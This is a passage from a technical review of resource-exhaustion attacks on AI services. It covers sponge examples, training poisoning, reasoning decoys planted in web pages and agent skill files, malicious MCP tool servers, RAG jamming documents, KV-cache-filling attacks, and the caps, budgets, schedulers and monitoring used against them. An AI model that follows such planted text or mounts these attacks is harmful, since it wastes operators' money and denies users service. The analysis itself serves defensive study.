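Foltz signed an agreement on 21 August 2026 to plead guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield. The charge carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine. If XLab is right that somebody hired the botnets that attacked DeepSeek, whoever hired them has not been publicly identified.

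## Requests that make a model compute for longer

A latency attack is an input crafted to make a model compute for far longer than a normal input would. It relies on the amount of computation each request takes, whereas a flood relies on the number of requests. The proxies in the earlier HTTP flood example sent 2,500 requests a second. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) exhausted the memory of a small server in about eight minutes with ten requests a minute, because each request kept the server computing for around four minutes.

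Such requests are hard to filter because they are well-formed, arrive slowly and may come from an account in good standing. A mathematician who asks for a long proof can use as much GPU time as an attacker, and the server has no direct way to distinguish their intentions.

### What an attack costs each side

The cost ratio measures how much an attacker gains from this:

cost ratio = defender's cost / attacker's cost.

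The ratio depends mostly on who pays for the tokens. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Hidden reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers, counts as output. Suppose a company runs a chatbot on this model, and an attacker finds a short prompt that draws 30,000 tokens. Each request costs the company $1.50, compared with 2.5 cents for a 500-token answer. The account costs and limits in the table are invented for illustration.

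| Attacker's account | Attacker pays | Company pays | Cost ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free: 5 cents to create, ten requests before a limit | $0.05 | $15 | 300 |
| Subscription: $20 a month, 20 requests a day | $20 | $900 | 45 |
| Billed by the token at the price the company pays | $1.50 per request | $1.50 per request | 1 |

If the company marks up its token price, the last ratio falls below 1 and the company profits from the attack. A company that develops its own model probably spends less per token than the list price, which lowers all three ratios.

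The attacker also has to find a prompt that works. Li and colleagues put the cost of this search at about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1, 10 cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 cents for a model from OpenAI, at mid-2025 prices. If the attacker spreads the cost of a 44-cent search over 100 free accounts, the ratio in the first row falls only from 300 to 276.

The ratio can be even higher if the attacker sends no requests. Many chatbots and coding assistants read web pages, documents and other people's code. An attacker can plant text in one of these sources with a single edit, and the attack then repeats at someone else's expense whenever a user's assistant reads that text.

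The ratio includes only money spent on computing. An extortionist might pay full price for tokens if the outage would cost the operator far more in lost customers.

### Sponge examples and sponge poisoning

Latency attacks on neural networks began in 2020, when researchers introduced sponge examples, inputs designed to increase a model's energy use and computing time. Sponge examples for text models exploited the way software splits text into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while an unfamiliar string of the same length may become many, so the model has more to process. The researchers also searched for inputs that led to long outputs. With full access to the models, they raised energy use by up to 26 times and computing time by up to 30 times.

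They then attacked Microsoft Azure's translation service, where they could observe only the response times. Inputs of 50 characters raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. *Energy-Latency Attacks*, a survey by Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), still cites this 6,000-fold increase as a leading example. The factor is so large partly because a normal translation took almost no time. A chatbot today may spend more than six seconds on an ordinary answer. The experiments also needed about 200,000 queries, which a provider could notice.

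Image models were much less exposed to these attacks, because most of them scale every picture to the same size and then perform the same number of steps. The researchers instead looked for images that activated more neurons. Some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so they save less when fewer neurons are at zero. These images raised energy use by 1 to 3% on a simulated chip, and the effect was too small to measure reliably on GPUs. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) found that attackers can skip most of the search, because plain, nearly uniform images activate about as many neurons as optimised ones, or more. Using plain images does not make the attack much more harmful.

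Most later attacks assumed that the attacker could see the model's internals. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list 19 attacks that work through a model's inputs, and only three include a version for attackers without that access. Some of the others target networks that stop early once their confidence in an answer is high enough, and keep that confidence low so that every layer runs. Others fill an object detector's output with false candidates, which the software then has to compare and discard.

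Sponge poisoning makes a model slow during training, so the attacker doesn't need to send it anything afterwards. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, consider a customer who pays an outside company to train an image classifier. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its prediction error. The attacker changes the quantity that some of the training updates minimise to

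prediction error − λ × number of active neurons,

where λ sets how strongly the training favours activity over accuracy. The finished model still classifies images well, so it passes the customer's accuracy test, but it activates more neurons for every image.

Cinà and colleagues tested two classifiers on three sets of images, with the attacker controlling 5% or 15% of the training updates. In the stronger version of the attack, energy use on a simulated chip that saves energy by skipping zeros rose by 22 to 57%, while accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points and sometimes improved. The attack can only take away the energy saved by skipping zeros, so hardware that doesn't skip them has no such saving to lose. In the worst case, the clean model used 62.7% of the energy it would have needed without zero-skipping, so the attack could not have raised its consumption by more than about 59%.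 Customers can repair a poisoned model with further training, but many outsource training because they can't afford to do it themselves.

### Longer answers and longer reasoning

An attacker can try to make a language model compute for longer by delaying the end marker that stops its answer, and the model doesn't need special hardware to be vulnerable. *Clawdrain* (2026) traces this line of research back to Engorgio, which searches for prompts that keep the end marker unlikely. The search requires access to the model's internal calculations, so the method can't be used against most commercial services.

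ThinkTrap removed this requirement. Li and colleagues sent short prompts to a model, counted the tokens in each reply and used the counts to choose the next prompts. They tried this on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and the small Llama 3.2, and considered an attack successful when the output reached their limit of 4,096 tokens. Four models reached it after a search that used 10,000 tokens, and the others needed up to 100,000. Llama 3.2 does no separate reasoning, so the weakness isn't confined to reasoning models.

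An output of 4,096 tokens is long for such a short prompt, but not extraordinary. At Fable 5's price it would cost 20 cents. Li and colleagues measured the larger effects, including a fall in throughput to 1% of normal, on their own servers to avoid disrupting commercial ones. The server that ran out of memory had four consumer graphics cards and used a general-purpose software library. The next section covers whether such requests slow other users as badly under modern scheduling.

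The prompts that Li and colleagues found on one model also worked poorly on others. Most unrelated models stopped before 800 tokens. The main exceptions were models trained on the same set of DeepSeek R1 outputs, which suggests that the weakness came from that training data. An attacker would therefore usually have to search for new prompts for each target, and perhaps after each update.

In the OverThink attack, the attacker hides a decoy problem in a web page that the model reads to answer a user's ordinary question. The model works through the decoy in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user's question, usually correctly, so the user notices only a delay. The most effective decoys had many small steps that the model could check and redo. A problem's difficulty for humans was a poor guide to its effectiveness, since the model used less than half as many reasoning tokens on International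 Mathematical Olympiad problems as on a simple puzzle.

Kumar and colleagues tested nine models. The largest increase they report, 46 times, is for OpenAI's o1 on a set of easy reading questions. On a set of factual questions the same model's increase was only 13 times. In absolute terms the two results are almost the same:

| OpenAI's o1 | Normal reasoning tokens | Under attack | Added tokens | Increase |
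| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual questions | 570 | 7,150 | 6,580 | 13× |
| Easy reading questions | 160 | 7,440 | 7,280 | 46× |

The decoy adds roughly 7,000 tokens whatever the question, so the multiple mostly reflects how little work the question needed without the decoy. The number of added tokens is a better measure of harm.

Newer models are no more resistant than older ones. Under attack, Claude 3.7 used 1,710 reasoning tokens on average and Fable 5 used 3,900. GPT-5 used 3,610, compared with 2,180 for the older o3-mini, although both used about 560 on the same questions without an attack.

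The attack also works on coding agents. Kumar and colleagues planted decoys in code, documentation and "skill" files, which give an agent instructions for a type of task. The skill files had the largest effect. Reasoning rose to 12.7 times its normal level in OpenCode with the Kimi K2.6 model, 4.3 times in OpenAI's Codex and 2.8 times in Anthropic's Claude Code. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 17 times, which doesn't match its results.) Claude Code also wrote extra files to solve the decoy, so its total output, including reasoning, rose more, from about 2,700 tokens to 11,200. Every program still passed its tests.

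*CODE* (2026) extends the idea to retrieval systems, which look up documents in a collection before the model answers. The attacker plants documents in the collection that contain contradictions, which the model spends a long time trying to resolve.

### Agents that keep calling tools

An agent is a program in which a language model calls tools, such as a search engine or a database, reads the results and decides what to do next. A limit on the length of one answer doesn't limit the whole task, because an agent that takes n steps of up to M tokens each can produce n × M tokens in total. With a limit of 16,384 tokens per step, six steps can produce 98,304 tokens.

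In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) exploited this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They altered tool servers to return the real result only after a long series of wordy calls. The attacker must control a tool the agent already uses, but needs no access to the model or the user's prompt. On six models, the average attacked task used between 57,000 and 90,000 output tokens. Between 76% and 96% of attacked tasks both ran long and ended with a correct answer, so checking answers would not have exposed the attack.

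Mistral Large had the largest relative increase, from 87 tokens normally to 57,255 under attack, or 658 times as many. Llama 3.3 used more tokens under attack, 81,830, but that was 315 times its normal 260. These tests ran in a simulator with simple tasks that needed a single tool. Real agents do more work even without an attack, so the same attack would increase their token use by a smaller multiple.

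Measurements closer to real use are lower. *Clawdrain* used a real API to test a malicious skill for OpenClaw, an agent people run on their own computers. The skill raised token use six- to sevenfold, according to *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026).

A tool can cause a long chain of calls even if everything it returns is true. *OverServe* (2026) gave an agent a status tool that correctly reported whether some records had settled. The agent finished in 5 calls when the records were quiet, but made 40 when they kept changing, and stopped only because it had reached its limit of 40 turns. These figures come from one model and include only three runs with quiet records. A busy database could have the same effect without an attacker. False error messages can also cause repeated calls. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) tests a defence against fake timeout messages with instructions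 to retry, and a genuine outage would produce similar messages.

Long chains are expensive for another reason. At each step the model rereads the conversation so far, including earlier tool results, and the provider charges for this text again. If the task starts with P tokens and each tool result adds T, the total input over N calls is

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T.

With P = 1,000 and T = 2,000, 20 calls use 400,000 input tokens and 40 calls use 1.6 million, so doubling the number of calls quadruples the input cost. At the price Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5.5 Pro, $60 per million input tokens, the input would cost $24 for 20 calls and $96 for 40, before any discount for text the provider has stored.

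Zhang and colleagues attacked agents by padding tool results and encouraging further calls. The most expensive of 69 attacked sessions cost $3.40, while the most expensive of nine normal ones cost 2.5 cents. They also report that one session processed 14,293 times as many input tokens as its first call, but this ratio is a poor measure of an attack's effect because it is high for any long session. When they compared attacked and normal sessions of the same four steps, the most direct attack raised the cost by only 25 to 31%. Nearly all the extra cost therefore comes from keeping the agent running for longer.

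### Documents that block an answer

A planted document can also make a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system decline to answer, which *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) calls jamming. The attacker writes a "blocker" document that resembles an expected question closely enough for the system to retrieve it and contains text that leads the model to withhold an answer. The system retrieved the blockers for more than 97% of the questions they targeted and never for unrelated ones. The share of blocked answers may be lower, because the model still has to follow the retrieved document.

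Jamming makes a question unavailable by causing the system to refuse it, not by slowing the system down. A refusal is short, so the system may even do less work than usual, but the user doesn't get a usable answer. An operator who measures availability by successful responses would count the refusal as a success. Each blocker affects only the questions it imitates, so someone might use jamming to suppress a particular complaint or safety warning in a company's internal search, but disabling the whole service this way would be laborious.

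### Slower service, larger bills and wasted energy

An outage, a financial loss and a waste of power can each occur alone and can affect different people, but papers on latency attacks often treat a rise in tokens as all three.

Other users get slower service only if the attack takes capacity they need. Zhou and colleagues ran ordinary requests alongside their attack on a machine with eight powerful GPUs, and throughput for those requests fell by about half. OverThink prompts, which occupied the model for a single turn, made little difference. A large provider with spare capacity might absorb either attack without other users noticing.

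Longer computation can increase the bill even if no user waits longer. Security researchers call deliberately increasing someone's bill this way "denial of wallet". Zhang and colleagues trace the term to serverless computing, where customers pay for the computing they use and an attacker can trigger work that they are charged for. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, puts both denial of wallet and ordinary denial of service under "unbounded consumption". Who pays depends on the contract. A developer with an API account pays for the extra tokens, while the operator of a free or flat-rate chatbot absorbs the cost. A company that owns its GPUs loses capacity instead, since its hardware costs stay much the same.

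A large bill can cause an outage. If a small company sets a monthly spending limit of $500, and planted text adds $1 to each of 500 requests on the first day, the company's service stops until somebody raises the limit. If there is no limit, the service keeps running while the company's losses grow.

Wasted energy matters most on battery-powered devices. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, studied spiking neural networks, which communicate in brief pulses and use almost no energy without them. Inputs tailored to each recording multiplied the estimated energy use by 1.5 to 2.6, while at least 98% of the classifications stayed the same. A single pattern added to every input, which would be far easier to use in practice, multiplied it by 1.09 to 1.24. At the upper end of that range, a sensor battery that normally lasts 24 hours would run out after about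 19 if the network used all of the sensor's power, though the sensor would give correct and timely results until then.

In a data centre, the energy these attacks consume costs far less than the GPU time. In one test, the attack by Zhou and colleagues increased consumption 561-fold, from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours, but that much electricity costs less than a dollar at typical prices.

### Output caps and budgets

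The simplest defence is to cap the length of an answer. Li and colleagues tried several caps on their small server. A cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and even at 256 tokens the service slowed considerably. It remained stable only at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which is too short for most of what people ask a chatbot to do. A stronger server could tolerate a higher cap, but the trade-off between answer length and stability would remain. The trade-off is worse for reasoning models, because the hidden reasoning may use up the allowance before the answer begins. Kumar and colleagues point out that users may then pay for an incomplete or empty response.

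Li and colleagues also tried using a detector to stop repetitive answers. It delayed the collapse by only a few dozen requests, since the long outputs varied their wording, and checking every user's answers slowed the service from the start. Alternating long requests with others protected the server from a single attacker, but honest users with long tasks waited longer, and several attackers at once could still fill the queue.

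Removing planted text before the model reads it would avoid these delays. Kumar and colleagues found that none of three commercial or open-source detectors flagged their decoys, which contain nothing offensive or forbidden. For decoys woven closely into a document, asking another model to filter the text brought the length of reasoning back to normal, but accuracy fell from 60% to 30% because the filter also removed useful information. The size of this loss is uncertain because the accuracy figures are evidently noisy. In the same test, the undefended model scored 60% with no attack and 100% under a different version of the attack.

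A budget limits the total that one user or task may spend. For an agent, this is much better than a cap on single answers because it covers the whole chain of calls. Zhou and colleagues found that budgets limited the worst case, but the attack generally still succeeded by using up the whole budget. An operator must therefore be able to afford the full budget for every account an attacker can open. At Fable 5's price, a free allowance of 50,000 output tokens a day is worth $2.50, so 1,000 fake accounts could cost the operator $2,500 a day. Cutting the allowance to 10,000 tokens would reduce this to $500, but an honest user could no longer ask a question that takes 30,000 tokens of reasoning. Checks that make accounts harder to open reduce the loss without shortening anyone's answers, though they add work for new users. The section on automatic filtering covers how operators enforce limits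 measured in tokens.

In the sessions Zhang and colleagues priced, a budget of 10 cents would have interrupted 51 of the 69 attacks and none of the nine normal sessions. But the normal sessions were short, and a long, legitimate task could easily cost more. To reduce the cost of each step, they also tried deleting old tool results, but agents then completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on those results. When they replaced the results with short summaries instead, agents completed 10 of the 12 tasks on one provider and 11 on the other. Zhang and colleagues also examined 95 randomly chosen public code repositories for MCP servers and found a relevant safeguard in just 17, only one of which limited cost.

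Budgets have another weakness against planted text. The request comes from an honest user, so the extra computation counts against that user's allowance. The operator's loss stays within the limit, but one poisoned web page may use up the user's daily quota, leaving them to wait until the next day or pay for more.

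## Attacks on the scheduler and memory that users share

A long answer costs the operator money, but it harms availability only if it makes other users wait longer or lose service. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2026 and found that a modern server largely protects other users until the memory they share fills up. Many papers on latency attacks assume that other users are harmed.

### Do long answers delay other users?

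*An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024) tested a small language model on rented cloud servers, with up to 100 clients querying it at once. When one of 10 clients, or five of 100, sent prompts designed to draw answers of the maximum length, normal users waited much longer and the number of requests completed per minute fell sharply. The extra delay was all in the queue, as normal requests took no longer to process once they had started.

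The servers that Li and colleagues attacked were easy to overload. The small server didn't run software built to serve many users, and a larger one, with eight Huawei accelerators, handled requests strictly in order of arrival.

Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on one NVIDIA L40S GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. They served it with vLLM, the continuous-batching system described earlier, and processed up to 16 requests at a time. When 50 to 75% of the requests were hostile, normal users' time to first token rose by only about 3 to 5.7%, which is less than 10 milliseconds on a typical wait of 0.15 seconds. The time per output token rose by about 5 milliseconds, or roughly 7%.

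### Why continuous batching protects them

Suppose the server has 16 slots and a hostile request takes one of them for five minutes. With continuous batching, the other 15 slots keep turning over, and a new user gets the next one that comes free. The hostile request delays others mainly while the server reads its prompt. Wang and colleagues derive a limit on the average delay it adds:

added wait ≤ time to process the hostile prompt / number of slots.

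If the prompt takes 100 milliseconds to process, the added wait is at most 6.25 milliseconds, regardless of the answer's length.

The limit applies only while the server has spare slots and memory. The average number of slots that hostile requests occupy is their arrival rate multiplied by how long each one runs. If one arrives every 30 seconds and runs for five minutes, they occupy 10 of the 16 slots, and a lightly used server can still serve everyone else. If one arrives every 15 seconds, they need 20 slots, and the queue keeps growing. This probably explains most of the disagreement. In the Engorgio experiment, normal requests ran at their usual speed but had to wait for a slot, as they would on a full server. The share of requests that are hostile is a poor guide to the harm, because it doesn't show how much of the server they occupy.

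Users' requests can also slow down before either limit is reached, because the GPU reads every active request's KV cache at each decoding step. The tool-calling attack by Zhou and colleagues halved the throughput of ordinary requests, and cut it by 66% in the worst case, even though the cache was never more than 35 to 74% full. Their tests of single long answers mostly agree with the isolation finding, although throughput fell by 15 to 20% on two of the six models in some tests. Long chains of tool calls may do more damage because the server must process a new prompt at every step.

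### How many requests fit in memory

The size of the KV cache follows from the model's design:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number.

A head is one of several parallel units that a model uses to look up earlier tokens. Qwen's published configuration gives 36 layers, 8 KV heads, a head size of 128 and a number format that takes 2 bytes:

2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, or about 147 kilobytes per token.

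This is less than a fifth of the figure for the older OPT model, partly because Qwen3-8B shares each set of keys and values among four query heads. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads.

Wang and colleagues let vLLM use 90% of the GPU's 48 gigabytes, or 43.2 gigabytes. The model's files, as Qwen distributes them, take up 16.4 gigabytes. That leaves 26.8 gigabytes, enough for about 182,000 tokens. The actual capacity is somewhat lower because the server also needs working memory.

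The GPU can hold more than 360 conversations of 500 tokens, but only 18 of 10,000 tokens, which take 1.5 gigabytes each, and only four of 40,960 tokens, the longest the configuration allows. With 16 slots, the cache fills only if requests average about 11,400 tokens, so memory was probably not the limit in the isolation test. A server that admits hundreds of requests at once can run out of memory with much shorter requests.

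Larger models don't always need more cache. The table adds figures from *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), converted to decimal units.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 KB | 0.7 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131 KB | 1.3 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | 147 KB | 1.5 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | 262 KB | 2.6 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 5.2 GB |

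DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but the smallest cache in the table, because it stores keys and values in compressed form. Compression lets a server hold more long requests at once, but each request's cache still grows with every token.

### What happens when the cache is full

A full cache first stops new requests from starting. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. If the first one in the queue doesn't fit, the scheduler doesn't check whether a later one would. Suppose there is room for 3,000 tokens and the first waiting request has a 5,000-token prompt. Ten requests of 200 tokens each would fit, but they have to wait behind it, a problem known as head-of-line blocking.

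Running requests also need more memory as they generate output. When none is left, vLLM interrupts the most recently admitted request, frees its memory and returns it to the front of the queue. This is called preemption. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, current versions recompute the lost cache by default instead of copying it to main memory and back, and frequent preemption can slow responses.

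Recomputing takes disproportionately long for long requests, because part of the work grows with the square of the length. A request that needs only a little more memory can trigger the preemption of one with thousands of tokens to rebuild, so an attacker can cause a lot of work with little effort once the cache is nearly full. Copying is often quicker than recomputing. At 25 gigabytes per second, moving the 1.5 gigabytes for a 10,000-token conversation takes 0.06 seconds.

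The longer delay is usually the wait for free space. Shi and colleagues followed one request on a server whose cache they had deliberately shrunk. The request paused for 21.5 seconds, resumed while the server generated 28 tokens, and then paused for another 26.3 seconds, a pattern they call KV thrashing.

Honest users with hard questions can cause the same stalls as an attack. Shi and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 399 olympiad-level mathematics problems, and the median answer was 17,089 tokens long. On each of three serving systems, including vLLM, 21 to 23% of the requests stalled for more than a minute, and about one in six stalled for more than five minutes. Honest users also make an attack cheaper by using up memory. In a simulation based on real traffic records, Wang and colleagues found that an attacker needed to spend about 40% less when the service was busy.

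### How large the slowdowns were

Wang and colleagues then designed Fill and Squeeze, an attack that fills the shared cache and keeps it nearly full. They tested it with ordinary-language prompts and with prompts from an earlier latency attack. The table shows normal users' mean time to first token in seconds, averaged over five runs on vLLM. The third column gives the result for whichever of three earlier attacks caused the longest wait.

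| Model | No attack | Worst earlier attack | Fill and Squeeze, ordinary prompts | Fill and Squeeze, earlier attack's prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

With ordinary prompts, users waited 68 to 743 times as long as with no attack. The paper's abstract gives a range of 75 to 742 times against the same baseline, but that range leaves out the DeepSeek model. The introduction's range of 20 to 280 times compares the attack with existing attacks instead, and the table only partly supports it. Compared with the worst earlier attack on each model, the stronger version of Fill and Squeeze made users wait 20 times as long on Qwen, 10 times as long on Gemma and only 1.2 times as long on DeepSeek.

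The results also weaken the paper's claim that earlier attacks barely affect other users. One of those attacks raised the wait about 80-fold on Gemma and more than 160-fold on DeepSeek. The server preempted requests 3,179 times in the Gemma run and 773 times in the DeepSeek run, so the cache had evidently filled. Enough long answers to fill the memory can therefore delay everyone without any special strategy.

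The delays affected users unevenly. On Qwen3-8B with ordinary prompts, the mean wait was 11 seconds, but the slowest 1% of requests waited about 400 seconds or more and accounted for at least 4 of those 11 seconds. Many users may have noticed little. On Gemma, long waits must have been common, because the mean was 98 seconds and the 99th percentile was 168. Answers also arrived more slowly once they had started, with gaps between tokens 2.4 to 5.6 times as long as normal.

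Other serving software can be more vulnerable. SGLang, a widely used alternative to vLLM, reserves room for up to 4,096 future tokens for each request it admits. In a cache of 182,000 tokens, 44 of these reservations leave almost no room, even if every answer is only 100 tokens long. The reservations reduce the risk of running out of memory halfway through an answer, but they block the queue earlier. On SGLang with Gemma, an earlier attack caused a mean wait of 267 seconds, compared with 212 seconds for Fill and Squeeze.

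### Would it work against a large service?

Wang and colleagues ran all their attacks on a single machine with eight GPUs, and most of them on one GPU. When they spread the model over more GPUs and kept the attack the same strength, four GPUs greatly reduced the delays and eight eliminated the threat. Memory for the cache grows faster than the number of GPUs, because the GPUs share one copy of the model:

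| GPUs | Memory left for the cache | Qwen3-8B tokens that fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26.8 GB | 182,000 |
| 2 | 70.0 GB | 475,000 |
| 4 | 156.4 GB | 1.06 million |
| 8 | 329.2 GB | 2.23 million |

Eight GPUs hold about 12 times as many tokens as one. A stronger attack might still fill their memory, and providers usually add GPUs because they have more customers, who use some of the extra memory.

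A large provider also runs many replicas, which are copies of the model, each with its own cache. Suppose it has 1,000 replicas, each the size of the single L40S server. If its load balancer spreads requests evenly, an attacker would have to keep about 18,000 conversations of 10,000 tokens going at once to fill every cache. Normal traffic would lower this number, but with a limit of five simultaneous requests per account, the attacker would still need thousands of accounts. If the load balancer instead keeps each user on one replica, a single account might fill that replica's cache, but only about 0.1% of users would share it. Those users could lose the service completely while the provider's overall availability hardly changed.

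There is little evidence from real deployments. Wang and colleagues worked with an industry partner to observe a production service with two replicas, each running a 235-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. They didn't attack the service, for fear of disrupting it, and checked only whether an outsider could estimate how full its cache was. This was harder with two replicas than with one. The cache was never more than 63% full, so the observation can't show what happens when a production service runs out of cache space.

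Some providers read prompts on one group of machines and write answers on another. This should keep many long answers from slowing the reading of new prompts. But each request still needs cache space on a machine that writes answers, so a user might see the first word promptly and then nothing for a minute. Wang and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

The attack also assumes that no customer has a memory quota. A quota helps only if it applies to the person or company behind the accounts, since an attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. The results therefore show a serious weakness in default settings on small servers, which many companies and universities run, but not that the same attack would stop ChatGPT or Claude.

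### Changing the scheduler

Wang and colleagues suggest several defences but measured few of them. Allowing small requests to pass a large one at the head of the queue would end most of the blocking. But a stream of small requests could then keep the large one waiting indefinitely, and an attacker could send small requests too. Preempting the request that uses the most memory, instead of the newest one, would often interrupt the attacker's request, but it would also interrupt legitimate long tasks.

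Limits on length are more reliable. Fill and Squeeze didn't increase the time to first token on a version of Llama 3.1 with a limit of 8,192 tokens and a tendency to stop early. The time per output token rose by 68%, from 32 to 54 milliseconds, although the paper calls this effect minimal. Limiting the number of requests a server runs at once can also prevent preemption, but requests then wait before they start instead. In tests by Shi and colleagues, a simple limit of this kind delayed the first token by several minutes.

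Their own system, Stint, allows preemption but is designed to limit the delays it causes. It saves interrupted requests in main memory, gives priority to those that have waited longest and lets each generate text for a while before it can be interrupted again. On the mathematics problems, no request paused for more than 50 seconds, compared with 11 to 14 minutes for the worst requests on the other systems. The tradeoff was that most long requests paused once, for about 30 seconds. These tests had no attacker, and Stint would give an attacker's long requests the same protected turns as everyone else's.

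Fair scheduling addresses a different problem, which is how much of the server each customer gets. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, point out that a limit on requests per minute, besides ignoring how long the requests are, turns customers away even when the GPU is idle. Their Virtual Token Counter keeps a running total for each customer:

service received = input weight × input tokens + output weight × output tokens.

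Output tokens usually have the higher weight because they take more GPU time. When there is room, the scheduler admits a request from the waiting customer with the lowest weighted token total. It raises the total of a customer who returns after a break, so that nobody can save up unused service and claim it all at once. If only one customer has requests, that customer can use the whole server.

Sheng and colleagues prove that when two customers both have requests waiting, the service they receive can differ by at most a fixed amount. If output is weighted at least as heavily as input, this amount is equivalent to twice the number of output tokens that fit in a batch. On the L40S server, that could be about 364,000 tokens, or two full caches. The guarantee prevents one customer from dominating the server for hours, but not from filling the cache for several minutes. The scheduler never interrupts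 a running request, so if an attacker fills an idle server with requests, customers who arrive later must wait for some of them to finish.

The scheduler also can't detect whether several accounts belong to one person. An attacker competing with nine honest customers gets about 10% of the service with one account and 91% with 91 accounts. Li and colleagues tested a scheduler based on the Virtual Token Counter, and it failed against several attackers at once.

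*Equinox* (2025) argues that token totals are an unfair measure because customers with equal totals can have very different kinds of requests. The difference is especially large for memory. A request that writes 10,000 tokens holds an average of 5,000 tokens in memory over 10,000 decoding steps, or 50 million token-steps. A hundred requests of 100 tokens each write the same amount of text but use only 500,000 token-steps in total. The long request takes up a hundred times as much memory over time, though a token counter records the same output for both customers.

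Giving each customer a fixed share of the cache would stop customers from affecting one another's memory. But if 100 customers divided the L40S server's cache equally, each would have room for only 1,820 tokens, and inactive customers' shares would sit unused. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) notes that strict separation is often too expensive for this reason, so many systems use looser limits that guarantee only that nobody is shut out completely. Neither vLLM nor SGLang has a built-in setting for dividing the cache fairly between classes of users, according to *A Biophysically-Inspired Feedback Controller for Multi-Class Cache Fairness* (2026). Operators with enough GPUs can instead put groups of customers on separate replicas, as vLLM recommends where isolation matters, so that a free user who fills one cache can't delay paying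 customers on another.

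## Monitoring traffic and load

Operators can take measurements at every stage of a request's path, but most attacks show up clearly at only one or two stages. An operator who watches only the network will miss a latency attack. During a flood, few requests reach the model servers, so an operator who watches only those servers may mistake the attack for a period of low demand.

### What operators can measure

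Flow records are the main source of information at the edge of the network. Each record summarizes one network conversation, listing the two addresses, port numbers, protocol, start time, duration, and number of packets and bytes. Many routers produce them in standard formats such as NetFlow and IPFIX. Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann (2025), in *MAWIFlow Benchmark*, compare flow records with full packet captures, which contain far more detail but take up much more storage.

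Routers can also export a random sample of packets. If a router samples one packet in 1,000, a flood of a million packets a second still produces 1,000 samples a second, but a conversation of 40 packets has only about a 4% chance of appearing in the sample.

Routers collect flow records for a while before sending them, so the records arrive late. *FlowSentry* (2025) tries to shorten this delay for internet providers. The delay matters because most attacks are short. Cloudflare found that 90.6% of network-layer attacks in the first half of 2026 ended in under ten minutes. If a router reports once a minute, a 35-second attack like the record-setting one of November 2025 can be over before the first report arrives.

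Large operators can avoid this delay by copying the traffic itself. *DDoS Detection at the Scale of One Hundred Tbps* (Xiao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes Canopy, a detection system that the Chinese company Tencent has run in its data centres for more than a year. Optical splitters divide the light in the incoming fibres, so detection servers get a copy of the packets while the originals continue undisturbed. Canopy detects an attack in about one second, which is not especially fast given that one attack on Tencent passed 900 Gbps within three seconds.

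The gateway, the software that checks accounts and quotas, can log each request's account, time and prompt length, whether it succeeded and how long it took. Because the gateway handles decrypted requests, an operator can use this log to distinguish two customers who share an IP address, or to find one account that sends requests from many addresses.

Model servers can report the number of input and output tokens per request, the length of the queue, the share of the KV cache in use, the number of preemptions, the time to first token and the time per output token. Averages can hide very long waits, like those some users had in the Fill and Squeeze tests, so an operator needs to track the longest waits as well as the mean.

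| Attack | Edge network | Gateway | Model servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Packet flood or reflection | Sharp rise in packets or bytes | Fewer requests | Load falls |
| SYN flood | Many conversations that never get past the opening packets | Fewer requests | Load falls |
| HTTP flood | More connections, each ordinary by itself | Sharp rise in requests or failed logins | Little change unless requests pass the login check |
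| Latency attack | Looks normal | Few requests, but each runs for a long time | High token counts, fuller cache, longer queue |
| Text planted in documents | Looks normal | Ordinary requests from honest accounts | More tokens per task |
| Diverted traffic | Traffic falls | Fewer requests | Load falls |

The ThinkTrap attack shows why a slow stream of resource-intensive requests looks normal in flow records. It sent ten requests a minute, and each produced up to 4,096 tokens. If the server sends each token in a 200-byte message, a full answer is about 0.8 megabytes, which is smaller than many web pages. Ten such answers a minute average about 1.1 megabits per second, less than a typical video stream. The requests stand out at the model server, where each one occupies memory for minutes.

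Diverted traffic looks like a drop in demand at every stage, so the operator has to send test requests from computers in other networks and check that they reach the real service.

### Thresholds and moving baselines

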